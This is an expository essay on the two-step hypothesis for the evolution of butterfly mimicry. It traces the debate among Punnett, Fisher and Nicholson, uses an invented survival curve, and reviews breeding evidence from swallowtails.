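# The two-step hypothesis for the evolution of mimicry

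## Mimicry and the problem of intermediate forms

According to the two-step hypothesis, mimicry evolves when a single mutation of large effect produces a rough likeness to another species and mutations of small effect then improve it. Mimicry here means a resemblance that protects an animal because predators mistake it for a species they have learned to avoid. Critics of natural selection had objected in the 1870s that an insect partway toward a new appearance may be easier prey than one that never began to change. Biologists developed the hypothesis, mostly through work on butterflies, to address this objection.

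A mimic is a species that gains by looking like a protected species, called the model. Sometimes only one form of a species is a mimic, and that form may include only some of the females.

In Batesian mimicry, a palatable or harmless species resembles a defended one. Hoverflies, the familiar case, have no sting, but many are black and yellow like wasps. *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli* (Taylor, Watson and colleagues, 2025) describes species that range from near-perfect imitations to no imitation at all. The resemblance benefits the hoverfly but harms the wasp, because a bird that eats a hoverfly and finds it palatable has less reason to avoid the next black and yellow insect.

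In Müllerian mimicry, all the species have a defence. *Trichromacy is insufficient for mate detection in a mimetic butterfly* cites the viceroy, monarch and queen butterflies, which are distasteful and have similar wings, so birds associate the bad taste with their common pattern. The species share the losses that occur while predators learn to avoid them. Suppose the birds in an area must kill 100 butterflies with a given pattern before they all learn to avoid it. A species of 1,000 with its own pattern loses 10 percent of its population, and a species of 3,000 loses about 3 percent. If the two look alike, the birds kill 100 out of 4,000, or 2.5 percent. Both species benefit, but the rarer one benefits much more.

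### What predators learn and what they confuse

Most palatable insects rely on camouflage to avoid being noticed by birds. Defended species often have bold patterns of red, black, yellow and white instead, which is puzzling because an insect may not survive being tasted. In *Mimicry*, the geneticist John Turner (1984) considered several explanations without settling on one. Birds may learn faster about prey that stands out. In an experiment he recounts, chicks attacked foul-tasting crumbs sooner when the crumbs contrasted with the background, but also gave them up sooner. A bold pattern also keeps a defended species from looking like the green and brown prey that birds are hunting for. And if a poison acts slowly, a bird that has eaten several insects can more easily connect its sickness with the one that looked different. Whichever explanation matters most, camouflaged prey and prey with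 warning colours end up looking very different.

Predators generalize, treating prey that somewhat resembles a known prey as if it were that prey, but less so as the resemblance weakens. Turner drew on two sets of experiments that traced this decline with coloured prey, one using electric shocks as punishment and the other an unpleasant taste. In both, the worse the experience, the further the avoidance spread to other colours. A predator with attractive food available will also pass over a poor mimic that it would otherwise attack.

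Taylor and colleagues watched wild great tits forage from small dishes whose lids each carried a 3D-printed insect. Dishes with a fly on the lid held a mealworm, and dishes with a wasp were empty. After three weeks of training, 88 percent of the first 15 dishes that the birds opened at each feeder were fly dishes. The experimenters then added dishes with insects intermediate between various flies and the wasp, all containing a mealworm. The birds opened the least wasp-like ones first, although the reward was the same. After about ten days' practice, they could tell even the best imitations from the wasp, but they still avoided insects that were 75 percent wasp more than those that were 50 percent or less. A mistake led only to a wasted visit, so birds that risked a real sting might well avoid a wider range of imitations. Because every printed insect sat in plain view, the experiment measured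 what an insect gains by looking more like a model, but not what it loses by giving up its camouflage.

### Why commonness hurts one kind of mimic and helps another

Turner simulated a learning bird on a programmable calculator, using rules that make the effect of numbers easy to follow. The bird attacks an unfamiliar butterfly with a probability of 0.50. One nasty meal cuts that probability to a fifth, or 0.10, while a pleasant meal cuts the probability of avoidance to a fifth. If the bird then eats a palatable mimic with the same pattern, the probability that it attacks the next butterfly rises from 0.10 to 0.82. The bird also forgets, so every five minutes the probability of attack moves 2 percent of the way back to 0.50.

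When Turner ran these rules with a palatable mimic, the bird ate the model and mimic much less often than a palatable butterfly with its own pattern, and slightly more often than a distinctively patterned butterfly as unpalatable as the model. The mimic gained considerably more than the model lost. When he made the mimic unpalatable too, both species did better than they would have with separate patterns. Mimicry changed from Batesian to Müllerian at the point where the mimic's taste was neutral.

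A Batesian mimic does best while it is rare. As it becomes more common, birds meet more palatable insects with the warning pattern, so the pattern protects it less. This negative frequency dependence can leave a species with two forms, because the mimetic form spreads only until it survives no better than the other.

In the swallowtail *Papilio polytes*, some females resemble the unpalatable butterfly *Pachliopta aristolochiae*, and the rest look like the males. Tsurui‐Sato, Sato and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence for frequency‐dependent selection maintaining polymorphism in the Batesian mimic Papilio polytes*, compared five of the Ryukyu Islands of Japan and found a larger share of mimetic females where the model was more abundant. They measured abundance as the number of models divided by the total number of models and mimetic females. Having more mimetic females lowers that figure, so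 the measure itself could not have produced the correlation. The genetic relatedness of the island populations did not explain the pattern either, though this comparison used only mitochondrial DNA, which is inherited through the female line. Five islands are a small sample, but a change on one of them, Miyako, is consistent with the pattern. The mimetic share there rose rapidly between 1975 and 1989, after the model became established.

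A defended species, by contrast, benefits from being common. The more common its pattern, the more birds already know to avoid it, and the smaller the share of the population that dies while other birds learn. A new pattern lacks this protection at first. *Balanced polymorphisms and their divergence in a Heliconius butterfly* reports experiments with live *Heliconius*, a distasteful group of butterflies from tropical America, in which predators attacked 36 to 37 percent of those with a foreign pattern and none with the local one. The gap was much narrower with artificial butterflies, at 5 to 11.5 percent for foreign patterns and 4 to 6.5 percent for local ones, probably because they did not flap or fly like real prey.

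### The half-changed insect

This explains why a close resemblance is useful, but it is harder to see how a species evolves one. In *Is Mimicry Due to Natural Selection?*, A. W. Bennett (1877) based his objection on two premises that Darwin's own followers accepted, that natural selection works extremely slowly and that it preserves only variations that are in some way beneficial. The first small changes that made one insect look more like another could hardly deceive a predator, so it was unclear why selection would preserve them.

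Darwin had already proposed a solution. In a passage new to the 1872 *Origin of Species*, according to the comparison of editions at Darwin Online, he wrote that imitation "probably never commenced between forms widely dissimilar in colour". In his account, the two species began somewhat alike, and selection improved the likeness. If the model later changed by degrees, the mimic followed it and could end up looking nothing like its own relatives. The mimic therefore never had to pass through a stage in which it did not resemble its model. But this explanation requires an initial resemblance, which a camouflaged ancestor of a brightly coloured mimic would seem to lack.

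Kikuchi and Pfennig (2009), in *High-model abundance may permit the gradual evolution of Batesian mimicry*, describe the problem with such an ancestor. A form halfway between camouflage and mimicry is too conspicuous to hide and too poor a likeness to deter predators. This problem is called an adaptive valley, a range of intermediate forms that survive less well than those on either side.

Turner illustrates the valley with a diagram by the geneticist Philip Sheppard from 1962, which plots fitness against appearance. Fitness peaks at the ancestor's pattern, which already benefits the insect. It may hide the insect, attract mates or help it regulate its temperature. Fitness peaks again at the model's pattern, and the width of this second peak depends on how far predators generalize. An insect between the two peaks has lost the old benefit but, in Turner's words, "fools not a single predator".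 Sheppard marked the part of the second peak that is higher than the ancestor's fitness. A mutant in that range has an immediate advantage, even if it resembles the model only inexactly.

Turner offers two pieces of indirect evidence that the first hump is real. Batesian mimicry of brightly coloured models is very rare among caterpillars, which suggests that for them the disadvantage of becoming conspicuous usually outweighs the benefit. And in many butterflies only the females are mimics. Turner expects stronger selection against changes in male colours, since males use them to signal to rivals and perhaps to mates. Neither observation measures the size of the hump, but both are what one would expect if old patterns have a value that the benefit of mimicry must exceed.

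Biologists have given three answers to the problem, and the main argument over them ran from 1915 to 1927:

- On the gradual hypothesis, which R. A. Fisher defended, natural selection builds mimicry throughout from many changes of small effect.
- On the saltational view, which R. C. Punnett defended, the mimetic pattern arises in a single large step, with a close resemblance from the start.
- On the two-step hypothesis, which A. J. Nicholson proposed, a major mutation carries the insect over the valley to a rough resemblance, and modifiers, genes that adjust the effect of another gene, then refine it.

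### An invented example

A made-up survival curve shows what the two-step answer requires. Let x stand for appearance, from 0 for the ancestor to 10 for the model, and let the chance of surviving to breed be

survival = 0.40 + 0.30·exp(−x²/2) + 0.50·exp(−(x − 10)²/8)

The first number is the baseline for an insect of this species whose appearance gives it no protection. The second term is the benefit of the old pattern, such as camouflage, which is 0.30 at x = 0 and disappears quickly as the insect's appearance changes. The third is the benefit of resembling the model, which is 0.50 for a perfect copy and fades more slowly as the resemblance weakens, because predators generalize.

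| Appearance x | Benefit of old pattern | Benefit of resemblance | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

An ancestor at 0 has a survival of 0.70. A small mutation, half a unit toward the model, lowers survival to 0.66, and selection removes the mutant. A mutant at 4 has a far lower survival. A mutant at 7 is well up the model's slope, and any further step in the same direction would raise its survival. But its survival is only 0.56, and it has to compete with ancestors whose survival is 0.70, so it will normally disappear before further steps can occur.

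The break-even point is just short of 8, and a mutation must land there or beyond to spread. After that, the half-unit step that was harmful at the start raises survival from 0.70 to 0.78, so selection can move the population toward 10 through modifiers alone. Turner's only condition is that the first mutation produce a mimic that survives better than the ancestor, even if the mimicry is poor. He adds that thousands of generations of selection have refined the ancestor's pattern, so it is unsurprising that most species never become mimics.

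The curve describes a mutant that is still rare. If the mimic became common enough to cut the value of a perfect resemblance from 0.50 to 0.40, survival at 8 would fall to 0.64, below the ancestor's, and the break-even point would move to about 8.5. A rough likeness can therefore spread at first and then stall, leaving both forms in the population, unless modifier genes improve the likeness.

### What counts as a large mutation

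The example does not specify how big a jump of 8 units would look to a person, or how it would show up in a breeding experiment. Turner insists on this because the word "major" had caused confusion. Whether a mutation is large in the sense that matters for mimicry depends on how much it changes the pattern relative to the range over which predators generalize. This is separate from whether geneticists can pick out the gene in crosses, which depends on their skill in analysis.

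Turner illustrates this with the silkworm. Four mutations turn a plain white caterpillar into an intricately patterned brown one with eye spots, a passable imitation of a snake. One mutation supplies the brown ground colour and the basis of the eye spots, and the other three add detail. A geneticist could follow each gene through a cross, yet each adds only a little to the pattern, so a mimic could have acquired them one at a time without a leap. Turner concedes that he had cheated somewhat, because the mutations probably produce so neat a result by bringing back patterns that the silkworm's wild ancestor had already evolved.

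The human eye is no better a guide to how large a change looks to a predator. Fisher (1927), in *On Some Objections to Mimicry Theory; Statistical and Genetic*, argued that the measured variation of the insects matters less than the variation in a predator's impressions of them, which is probably much greater because of haste, inattention and bad light. Predators also weigh traits unequally. The great tits that Taylor and colleagues tested were better at discriminating by colour and size than by pattern and shape, and some invertebrate predators, especially crab spiders and mantises, discriminated less well than the birds. The same change may therefore look large to a great tit but slight to a mantis.

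The range of generalization can also vary from place to place for the same model. Kikuchi and Pfennig describe a "cone of protection" around the model's appearance, which widens as the model becomes more abundant or more dangerous, because attacking anything that looks like it becomes riskier. In the invented example, doubling the width of the model's hump (putting 32 in place of 8 in the last term) lowers the break-even point from about 8 to about 6.25, so some mutations that fell short before would now succeed. The valley remains, with survival of about 0.50 at its lowest, and widening that hump alone will never remove it, because the old pattern's benefit falls so steeply near the start. If the old pattern were less beneficial, or its benefit declined more gradually, a wide enough cone would turn the valley into a continuous slope, and Fisher's small steps would be enough. Kikuchi and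 Pfennig looked for this in the scarlet kingsnake, a harmless mimic of the venomous eastern coral snake, and found a valley where coral snakes were rare but none where they were common.

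## Papilio polytes: Punnett, Fisher and Nicholson

Biologists first argued about whether mimicry evolves in large or small steps over *Papilio polytes*, the swallowtail whose mimetic females are more common on islands where their model is more common. They understood its inheritance better than that of any other mimic, because the entomologist J. C. F. Fryer had spent almost two years breeding it in Ceylon (now Sri Lanka). Punnett (1915) based his case for saltation in *Mimicry in Butterflies* on Fryer's results. In 1927 Fisher and Nicholson examined the same results and disagreed with each other, and one of them also disagreed with Punnett.

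### Three females and two genes

The males all look alike. They are blackish, about four inches across, with a band of six yellowish-white patches on the hind wings. The females have three forms, which naturalists took for separate species until Alfred Russel Wallace showed in 1866 that all three belong to the same species as the males. Punnett labelled the forms M, A and H.

| Form | Appearance | Supposed model | Genes, in Punnett's letters |
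|---|---|---|---|
| M | Like the male | None | No X |
| A | Paler fore wings with dark ribs; white patches and red crescents on the hind wings | *Pachliopta aristolochiae* | X without Y |
| H | Dark fore wings with a white band; only red markings on the hind wings | *Pachliopta hector* | X and Y |

The geography broadly supports mimicry. The H form, like its model *P. hector*, lives only in India and Ceylon. The A form generally accompanies *P. aristolochiae*, and in northern China, beyond that model's range, collectors had found only M females. Punnett knew of exceptions. The H form occurs on the lower Himalayas, well north of *P. hector*, and in Ceylon the three forms seemed to keep the same proportions at every altitude, although *P. hector* becomes rare halfway up.

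He was also unimpressed by the likeness. Both models have scarlet bodies and the mimics have black ones. The models fly evenly on rapidly beating fore wings, whereas *P. polytes* lumbers up and down, and Punnett could tell them apart at 40 to 50 yards. He spent days chasing *P. polytes* at Trincomalee, on the coast of Ceylon, and never went after a model by mistake. At a distance he was more likely to confuse an A female with a male. So when he argued that the mimetic patterns had arisen in a single leap, he meant that the leap had produced the pattern the butterfly has now, not that this pattern was an excellent copy.

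One of Fryer's pedigrees shows how the breeding evidence works. It began with two wild H females whose mates he had never seen. One had 10 M and 7 H daughters, and the other had 7 M and 26 H. A butterfly has two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Suppose one copy of the mimetic version of a gene is enough to make a female mimetic. If one parent has a single copy of that version and the other has none, half the daughters should be mimetic. If both parents have a single copy, three-quarters should be. The first family is roughly consistent with one-half, and the second with three-quarters.

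In the second family, some of the sons should have inherited two copies. Fryer mated one of the sons with an M female from the first family, and all 12 daughters were of the H form, as expected if that son had two copies. The offspring should have had one copy each, so matings between brothers and sisters should have restored the three-to-one ratio. Two such pairs produced 16 H and 3 M daughters in total.

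Fryer needed a second gene to explain the difference between A and H. In Punnett's notation, X turns an M female into an A female, and Y turns an A female into an H female but has no effect without X. Males carry both genes and pass them on but never show the mimetic patterns. Females with one copy of X looked the same as females with two, and no brood contained intermediates between the three forms.

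The Royal Society sent Fryer's paper to a referee on each side of the argument about evolution. William Bateson's work had inspired the view that new forms arise by sudden mutation, while E. B. Poulton was a leading defender of gradual selection. *Referee's report by Edward Bagnall Poulton* (1913) recommended publication in full but attached a sheet of modifications. *Referee's report by William Bateson* (1913) also recommended publication in full, without modifications. The later disagreement was about how to interpret Fryer's crosses.

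### Why Punnett inferred a leap

Poulton believed that the A form had evolved gradually from the M form, and the H form from the A form. Punnett replied that the forms should then differ in many genes, one for each small step. Cross-breeding should shuffle those genes and bring back at least some of the intermediate stages.

Breeders had seen this happen in varieties whose history they knew. The pale pink sweet pea descends from the wild purple one through a series of distinct steps, and crossing the two reproduces those steps. When breeders cross an orange rabbit with a wild grey one and then inbreed the offspring, they get black, tortoiseshell and chocolate rabbits, which are stages in the origin of the orange. The dwarf "Cupid" sweet pea, by contrast, appeared suddenly among normal plants, with nothing in between, and in crosses it behaves as if a single gene separates it from them. The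 females of *P. polytes* behave like the Cupid, so Punnett concluded that they had originated in the same way.

On this view, a new mimetic form would spread if birds avoided it, and might replace the old one, but selection had no part in shaping it. Punnett wrote that selection "does not bring about the likeness, neither does it accentuate it." The two-step hypothesis is compatible with the first claim, at least for the initial rough likeness, but not with the second.

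To explain how a random mutation could match the pattern of another species, Punnett suggested that different groups of butterflies share a limited stock of pattern genes, so the same combination can turn up in more than one group. He thought mice, rabbits and guinea pigs have several coat colours in common for the same reason. Shared genes would also explain why related mimics so often resemble related models. The suggestion makes a chance match between two butterflies more plausible, but it does much less to explain why a fly looks like a wasp.

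### Fisher's switch

Fisher accepted the results of Fryer's crosses. He even accepted that each of the two genes had arisen suddenly and had stayed the same ever since, but he rejected the idea that the patterns they produce had the same history.

A gene like X determines which of two patterns a female develops. Many other genes help to build each pattern, and those can keep evolving. The two patterns that X switches between today may therefore be quite unlike the two it switched between at first. Punnett's conclusion follows only if neither pattern has changed since X appeared, which Fisher called a "gratuitous assumption".

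He made the point with the guppy, *Lebistes*, in which a single gene apparently determines sex. By Punnett's reasoning, a female guppy with her complete reproductive system must have arisen from a male in one mutation, or a male from a female. That is impossible, since neither could have bred before the other existed. The gene must be older than separate sexes, and males and females must have diverged while it continued to act as the switch between them. Mallet and Hoekstra (2016), in *Ecological Genetics*, call it a "bizarre coincidence" that the mimicry gene later found in *P. polytes* is *doublesex*, itself a sex-determination gene.

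### The hooded rats

The guppy shows that the reasoning is unreliable, but Fisher also wanted evidence that selection can transform a pattern while its inheritance stays simple. He found it in W. E. Castle's work on hooded rats, which have a black and white coat instead of a solid-coloured one, known as "self". A rat is hooded only if it has two copies of the hooded gene.

Castle selected for more or less pigment and easily obtained hooded rats that were almost entirely black, others that were almost entirely white, and stable strains in between. When he crossed any of them with self (solid-coloured) rats, the hooded pattern was still inherited as if controlled by one gene. Either selection had picked out slightly different versions of the hooded gene, or the gene was unchanged and selection had accumulated modifier genes.

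A backcross tested whether selection had changed the hooded gene itself or acted on its modifiers. The experimenters mated rats from the selected strains with self rats from unselected stock, inbred the young, and examined the hooded grandchildren. Each of these must have inherited both its hooded genes from the selected strain, because the self grandparent carried none. If the hooded gene had changed, the hooded grandchildren of a dark strain should have been as dark as that strain. If selection had acted on the modifiers, the grandchildren should have been paler, because they would have inherited modifiers from both grandparents.

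Suppose, for illustration, that pigment covers 90 percent of the coat in the selected dark strain and 50 percent in ordinary hooded rats. If selection had changed the hooded gene itself, the hooded grandchildren would have 90 percent coverage. If it had changed the modifiers, and their effects add up, the grandchildren would average about 70 percent. The actual grandchildren were less dark than the selected strain, so selection had changed the modifiers rather than the hooded gene.

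The rat results also suggest why Fryer found no intermediates. Self rats passed on modifiers of the hooded pattern although they had no hooded gene. The three forms of *P. polytes* interbreed, so an M female in Ceylon could likewise carry all the genes that have improved the A and H patterns without showing their effects. In a cross between M and H, X and Y would then segregate, but both parents would contribute much the same modifiers, so no half-improved mimics would appear. A breeder could detect the modifiers only by crossing in butterflies from a population that had never evolved the mimetic form, and Punnett had no results from such a cross.

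### How large was the first step?

Fisher's argument refutes the inference from single-gene inheritance to saltation, but it does not show that saltation never happens. Fryer would have seen the same ratios if X had produced the modern A pattern at once, if it had produced a crude version that modifiers improved, or if it had started with a barely visible change.

Punnett had used the black form of the peppered moth, which replaced the pale form across much of industrial England, to show how fast a new form can take over. Mallet and Hoekstra report that one insertion of DNA made the moth black in a single step, and they conclude that Fisher was wrong about some switch genes. They think butterfly mimicry is different. Darkening the whole insect is a simple change, whereas matching another species in detail probably required many changes, contrary to what Punnett thought. They also disagree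 with Fisher, who expected these changes to be in modifiers scattered among the chromosomes, because many of them seem to be close together in and around the switch gene.

The rats also do not show that the first step was small. Castle began with animals that were already black and white, and selection then changed how much of each colour they had. His experiment is good evidence that selection can refine a pattern, but not evidence of how a pattern first departs from the ancestral one.

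Fisher's account allows for a large first step. He saw no reason to think that X had made an effective mimic when it first appeared, but he suggested that a species with two forms must start with a gene that has "a fairly marked effect" and whose frequency is stable. The stability need not come from mimicry. Fryer had noticed many sterile pairings, and Fisher thought that something in the butterfly's reproduction might maintain both forms, perhaps greater fertility in individuals with one copy of the gene. Selection by birds could then turn one form into a mimic.

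This would be another way across the adaptive valley. In the invented survival curve given earlier, a mutant at 7 survives with a probability of 0.56, against 0.70 for the ancestor, and would normally disappear. If carriers of a single copy left more than 25 percent more offspring per survivor, the mutant could still spread, and modifiers could start to improve its resemblance to the model before that resemblance gave it a net survival advantage. Fryer's sterile pairings are weak evidence that anything like this happened. But the possibility means that Fisher's switch gene did not have to meet the two-step hypothesis's requirement that the first mutant survive better than its ancestor because of the resemblance.

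### The mimicry ring in Ceylon

Punnett had a separate argument for a large first step, based on a mimicry ring rather than on breeding. A mimicry ring is a group of species in one place that share a warning pattern. In Ceylon, the distasteful butterfly *Danais chrysippus* and a darker relative look much alike, and the females of *Hypolimnas misippus*, *Elymnias undularis* and the fritillary *Argynnis hyperbius* resemble them. The males of these three species look different. The male *H. misippus* is black with large white patches, the male *E. undularis* is a nearly uniform purple-brown, and the male *A. hyperbius* has the usual pattern of a fritillary.

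Darwin's solution was that model and mimic began somewhat alike. If the males show what each species looked like before its females became mimics, this could explain all three species only if the distasteful butterflies had once resembled three quite different males. Punnett thought few entomologists would accept that. The females of at least two species must then have started with a mutation big enough for predators to confuse them with the models at once.

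He then asked why anyone should suppose that there had been intermediate stages if mutations could do that much. This argument goes too far, because a mutant that predators sometimes confuse with the model may still be a poor copy with plenty of room for improvement. The ring supports Punnett's claim of a large first step, but his claim that it was also the last step relied on Fryer's crosses, which Fisher had shown could not support it.

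Fisher did not accept the large first step either. He traced Punnett's difficulty to the entomologist G. A. K. Marshall's claim that a common defended species cannot evolve toward a rarer one, a claim Fisher believed he had refuted. If defended species can converge, the palatable females might have begun by copying different defended species, each already a little like them, and then followed those species as they grew more alike. This would allow a gradual history, but it requires a suitable defended species close to each of the original patterns, and Fisher gave no evidence that such species had existed.

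### Was selection acting at all?

Punnett also doubted that birds exerted much selection on the butterfly in Ceylon. If he was right, it would be hard to believe that they had refined its patterns.

Fryer had collected 155 wild caterpillars and raised 66 males, 49 mimetic females and 40 M females. The mathematician H. T. J. Norton had calculated for Punnett how fast such proportions should change. If non-mimetic individuals have a 10 percent disadvantage, their share of the population drops from four-ninths to less than one-fortieth in 70 generations. With a 1 percent disadvantage, the same drop takes nearly 700 generations. The change in *P. polytes* would be about half as fast, because the males are not mimetic. Even so, a 2 percent advantage for mimetic females should have made M females rare in the 150 years or so, or about 600 generations, since naturalists first described the species.

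Yet M females were still abundant. It also does not seem that mimics had once been rare and were still increasing, since naturalists had described both mimetic forms by 1776, before the M form appeared in the literature. Punnett concluded that the advantage of mimicry was either zero or too small to detect.

He took the proportions themselves as a sign of equilibrium, since 49 to 40 is close to 5 to 4. The reasoning came from a rule that the mathematician G. H. Hardy had published in 1908. Suppose that individuals with two copies of a gene, one copy and no copies occur in the proportions p : 2q : r. If they mate at random and no selection acts, those proportions stay the same from one generation to the next as long as

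pr = q²

The proportions 1 : 4 : 4 satisfy the rule, because 1 × 4 = 2², and they give five mimetic females for every four non-mimetic ones. Fisher pointed out that these proportions are not special. Endless others satisfy the rule, including 1 : 2 : 1, which gives three mimetic females for every non-mimetic one. Without selection, a population that chance moves from one of these mixtures to another has no tendency to return.

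A stable ratio needs negative frequency dependence, which Batesian mimicry provides. Norton assumed a constant advantage in his calculation, so the persistence of all three female forms is evidence against that assumption, not against selection.

### What Nicholson proposed

Later writers trace the two-step hypothesis to an address also dating from 1927, A. J. Nicholson's *A New Theory of Mimicry in Insects*. Nicholson was a lecturer in entomology at the University of Sydney, and he and Fisher did not cite each other. He described a large first mutation and its later refinement, but he was mainly trying to explain how selection could produce mimicry in butterflies that birds seldom attack and that seem no more successful than their non-mimetic relatives.

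He argued that the enemies that limit a butterfly's numbers are usually not the ones that shape its appearance. Parasites and predators kill most butterflies as eggs or caterpillars. A colleague, G. A. Waterhouse, had left 130 eggs of one species on a tree in his garden and got a single adult. Of about 50 that he moved to a gauze cage, more than 40 percent survived. If birds spare a few extra adult mimics, the population does not grow, because the enemies of the caterpillars kill the surplus. But those enemies kill the young of mimics and non-mimics alike, so they do not undo the birds' small effect on the proportion of mimics.

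Suppose 100 of 1,000 adults are mimics, and birds kill none of the mimics but a tenth of the others before they breed. The mimics' share rises from 10 percent to about 11 percent, and it will still be about 11 percent when the next generation emerges, however many caterpillars have died. The gain builds up over successive generations.

This also gave Nicholson an answer to one of Punnett's stronger objections. Punnett did not see how the same birds could be fooled by a rough likeness and yet be discerning enough for selection to perfect it. Nicholson replied that a mimic only has to escape slightly more often than other members of its species, even if it fails to fool most birds. Predation by birds can therefore favour a crude mimic over a non-mimic, and later a good mimic over a crude one, without any change in the birds' eyesight or habits.

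Nicholson did not explain every mimic by the same kind of mutation, but on *P. polytes* he sided with Punnett. He believed that the A pattern had been "complete from the time of its first appearance" and that a second mutation had produced the H pattern from it. His evidence was the breeding results and the restriction of mimicry to females. Mutations that show in only one sex are rare, and he found it incredible that a long series of small mutations could all have been of this type. Fisher's switch gene removes that difficulty too. A modifier that acts only on the pattern produced by X will show only in females, because no male develops the pattern.

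Nicholson drew the opposite conclusion from flies and beetles that look like wasps. Some of the flies have unusually long antennae, which became longer in different ways in related species. Many have a dark front edge to the wing that looks like a wasp's folded wing, or a narrow waist that is in the right place but formed from a different part of the body. Nicholson could not think of a mechanism that would produce all these features together, so he concluded that selection must have assembled them from separate mutations. In his view, the first mutation could have been small, because the fly *Miltinus viduatus* would look considerably like certain wasps if it just became yellow enough.

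Nicholson gave the two-step account in his discussion of mimics whose relatives look nothing like the model. He reasoned that such a mimic must have begun with a very great change, probably a large mutation, that happened to make it resemble a suitable model. This became the species' normal appearance, and later mutations improved the resemblance. Critics had objected that selection can preserve a mutation but cannot alter it, so a rough likeness would stay rough. Nicholson answered, "It is the mimetic resemblance which is modified, not the original mutation." Fisher drew the same distinction with the rats, and had experimental evidence for it.

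That passage contains all the essentials of the two-step hypothesis, including the point that a first mutant needs only a relative advantage. Nicholson's evidence was much weaker than his reasoning. His best evidence for large mutations came from butterflies that he thought had needed no refinement. For refinement, he relied most on wasp mimics, which may not have needed a large mutation. He had no species in which breeding had revealed both steps, and he admitted that biologists had mostly inferred what they knew about the mutations behind mimicry.

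Nicholson was probably not the first to think of the two-step hypothesis, and the critics he was answering had evidently met it before. Twelve years earlier, Punnett had attributed to unnamed "writers on these questions" the view that mutation first produces a "rough-hewn resemblance" and selection then polishes it. Punnett also cited a 1913 article by Poulton as a sign that even the staunchest supporters of mimicry theory now admitted that selection could not begin until predators might confuse the two species. Nicholson still deserves credit for stating the hypothesis clearly and for showing how weak selection could carry out the second step.

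### Goldschmidt, Sheppard and Ford

In 1945, despite the compromise, the geneticist Richard Goldschmidt revived the view that mimicry arises complete. According to Turner, Goldschmidt attributed mimicry to "systemic mutations", his term for wholesale reorganizations of the hereditary material, which would produce a high-grade mimic immediately. Turner thinks Goldschmidt held this view largely because it suited his wider theory of evolution, in which such mutations were central.

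Goldschmidt cited Nicholson in his support, which evidently surprised Turner, who regards Nicholson as the one who came closest to the truth. It is less surprising given that Nicholson's 1927 address, in discussing *P. polytes*, accepted that a butterfly's mimetic pattern could appear complete in one mutation. Fisher's objection still applied, however. The fact that a single gene now separates two forms was no better evidence for a leap in 1945 than it had been in 1915.

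Philip Sheppard in 1962 and his former teacher E. B. Ford in 1964 adopted the other part of Nicholson's address, the two-step account. They combined the large first step that Punnett had inferred from the mimicry ring with the modifiers that Fisher had used to argue against him. They also extended the account to the polymorphic swallowtails, which Nicholson had left to Punnett.

Punnett required only that the first mutant be similar enough to the model for an enemy to confuse the two, and he rejected later refinement because he thought Fryer's crosses had ruled it out. Turner's explanation of Punnett's insistence on a complete leap is therefore not quite fair to him. Turner says that Punnett worked long before anyone understood how predators generalize, and so assumed that the mutation had to match the model's pattern exactly. Still, generalization gave Sheppard a measurable reason why an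 inaccurate mimic should gain any protection, which Punnett and Nicholson had lacked. By then Sheppard was also working with Cyril Clarke on crosses between different races of swallowtail, which could reveal modifiers that Fryer's crosses would have missed.

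## Swallowtail butterflies: the first gene and its modifiers

Clarke and Sheppard crossed different species of swallowtail as well as different races. Different species seldom mate in a cage, so Clarke paired them by hand, holding a male and a female together until their genitalia locked. He and Sheppard used this technique to produce the best early evidence for the two-step hypothesis in Batesian mimics.

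### One gene for black

The black swallowtail of eastern North America, *Papilio polyxenes*, mimics the distasteful *Battus philenor*. Several of its relatives, including the Old World swallowtail *P. machaon*, are mostly yellow. Turner considers *P. polyxenes* a clearer case than *P. polytes* because breeders do not have to disentangle the genetics of several female forms.

In *Further Observations on Hybrid Swallowtails*, Clarke and Sheppard (1953) reported that hybrids between *P. polyxenes* and *P. machaon* were black whichever species was the mother. The influence of *P. machaon* showed only in minor features, such as partly yellow legs and the shape of the black mark in the eye spot on the hind wing.

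Black is therefore dominant. To find out how many genes produce it, Clarke and Sheppard took a hybrid between *P. machaon* and another black species, *P. brevicauda*, and mated it back to *P. machaon*. A single gene should give equal numbers of black and yellow offspring, while many genes should give a range of shades. Eight butterflies had emerged by the time they wrote, two black and six yellow, with nothing in between. One black butterfly had the eye spot of *P. machaon*, and four yellow ones had the hybrid's, so at least one gene besides the one for ground colour must affect the eye spot.

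Eight butterflies are too few to establish a ratio. Clarke and Sheppard's crosses between hybrids had failed because the offspring died, but Loeliger and Karrer (2000) succeeded with such crosses in *Unusual demonstration of autosomal dominant inheritance of the black coloration*. They raised 62 grandchildren of *P. polyxenes* and *P. machaon*, of which 49 were black and 13 yellow. If a single dominant gene controls the color, the expected numbers are 46.5 and 15.5. When they mated one of the yellow males to a *P. machaon* female, all 32 offspring were yellow, as expected if he had no copy of the black gene.

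Turner summarises later crosses in which Clarke and Sheppard found several further genes that adjust the yellow spots of *P. polyxenes* and improve its likeness to the model. *P. brevicauda*, which lives in eastern Canada and is not a mimic, has the black gene but lacks these modifiers. The 1953 hybrids between the two species gave an early hint of this, because the daughters' spots were intermediate between the narrow, faint band of *P. polyxenes* females and the broad, striking band of *P. brevicauda* females.

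*P. brevicauda* provides the best evidence for the order of the steps. If it and *P. polyxenes* inherited the black gene from a common ancestor, that ancestor was probably black before the line leading to *P. polyxenes* acquired its spot modifiers. The modifiers would also have been of little use to a yellow butterfly, which would look nothing like *B. philenor* however its spots were arranged. But the ancestors of *P. brevicauda* may have been good mimics that later lost the modifiers. A species can also be black without being a mimic, so black may have spread at first for some other reason and only happened to be a useful starting point for mimicry. In that case, the first black butterflies did not need to fool any predator.

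The change of colour probably looked large to birds, since the great tits in the experiment with printed insects were better at telling prey apart by colour than by pattern. It is less certain that the colour changed in a single step. The three-to-one ratio shows only that one gene now causes the difference, and that gene may have changed several times since the first dark butterfly appeared.

Turner cites a similar result from Platt's crosses in *Limenitis*, the genus that includes the viceroy. The non-mimetic species have conspicuous white bars, and a major mutation removes them in the mimics. The crosses are good evidence that one gene makes a large difference, but they do not show whether smaller improvements followed.

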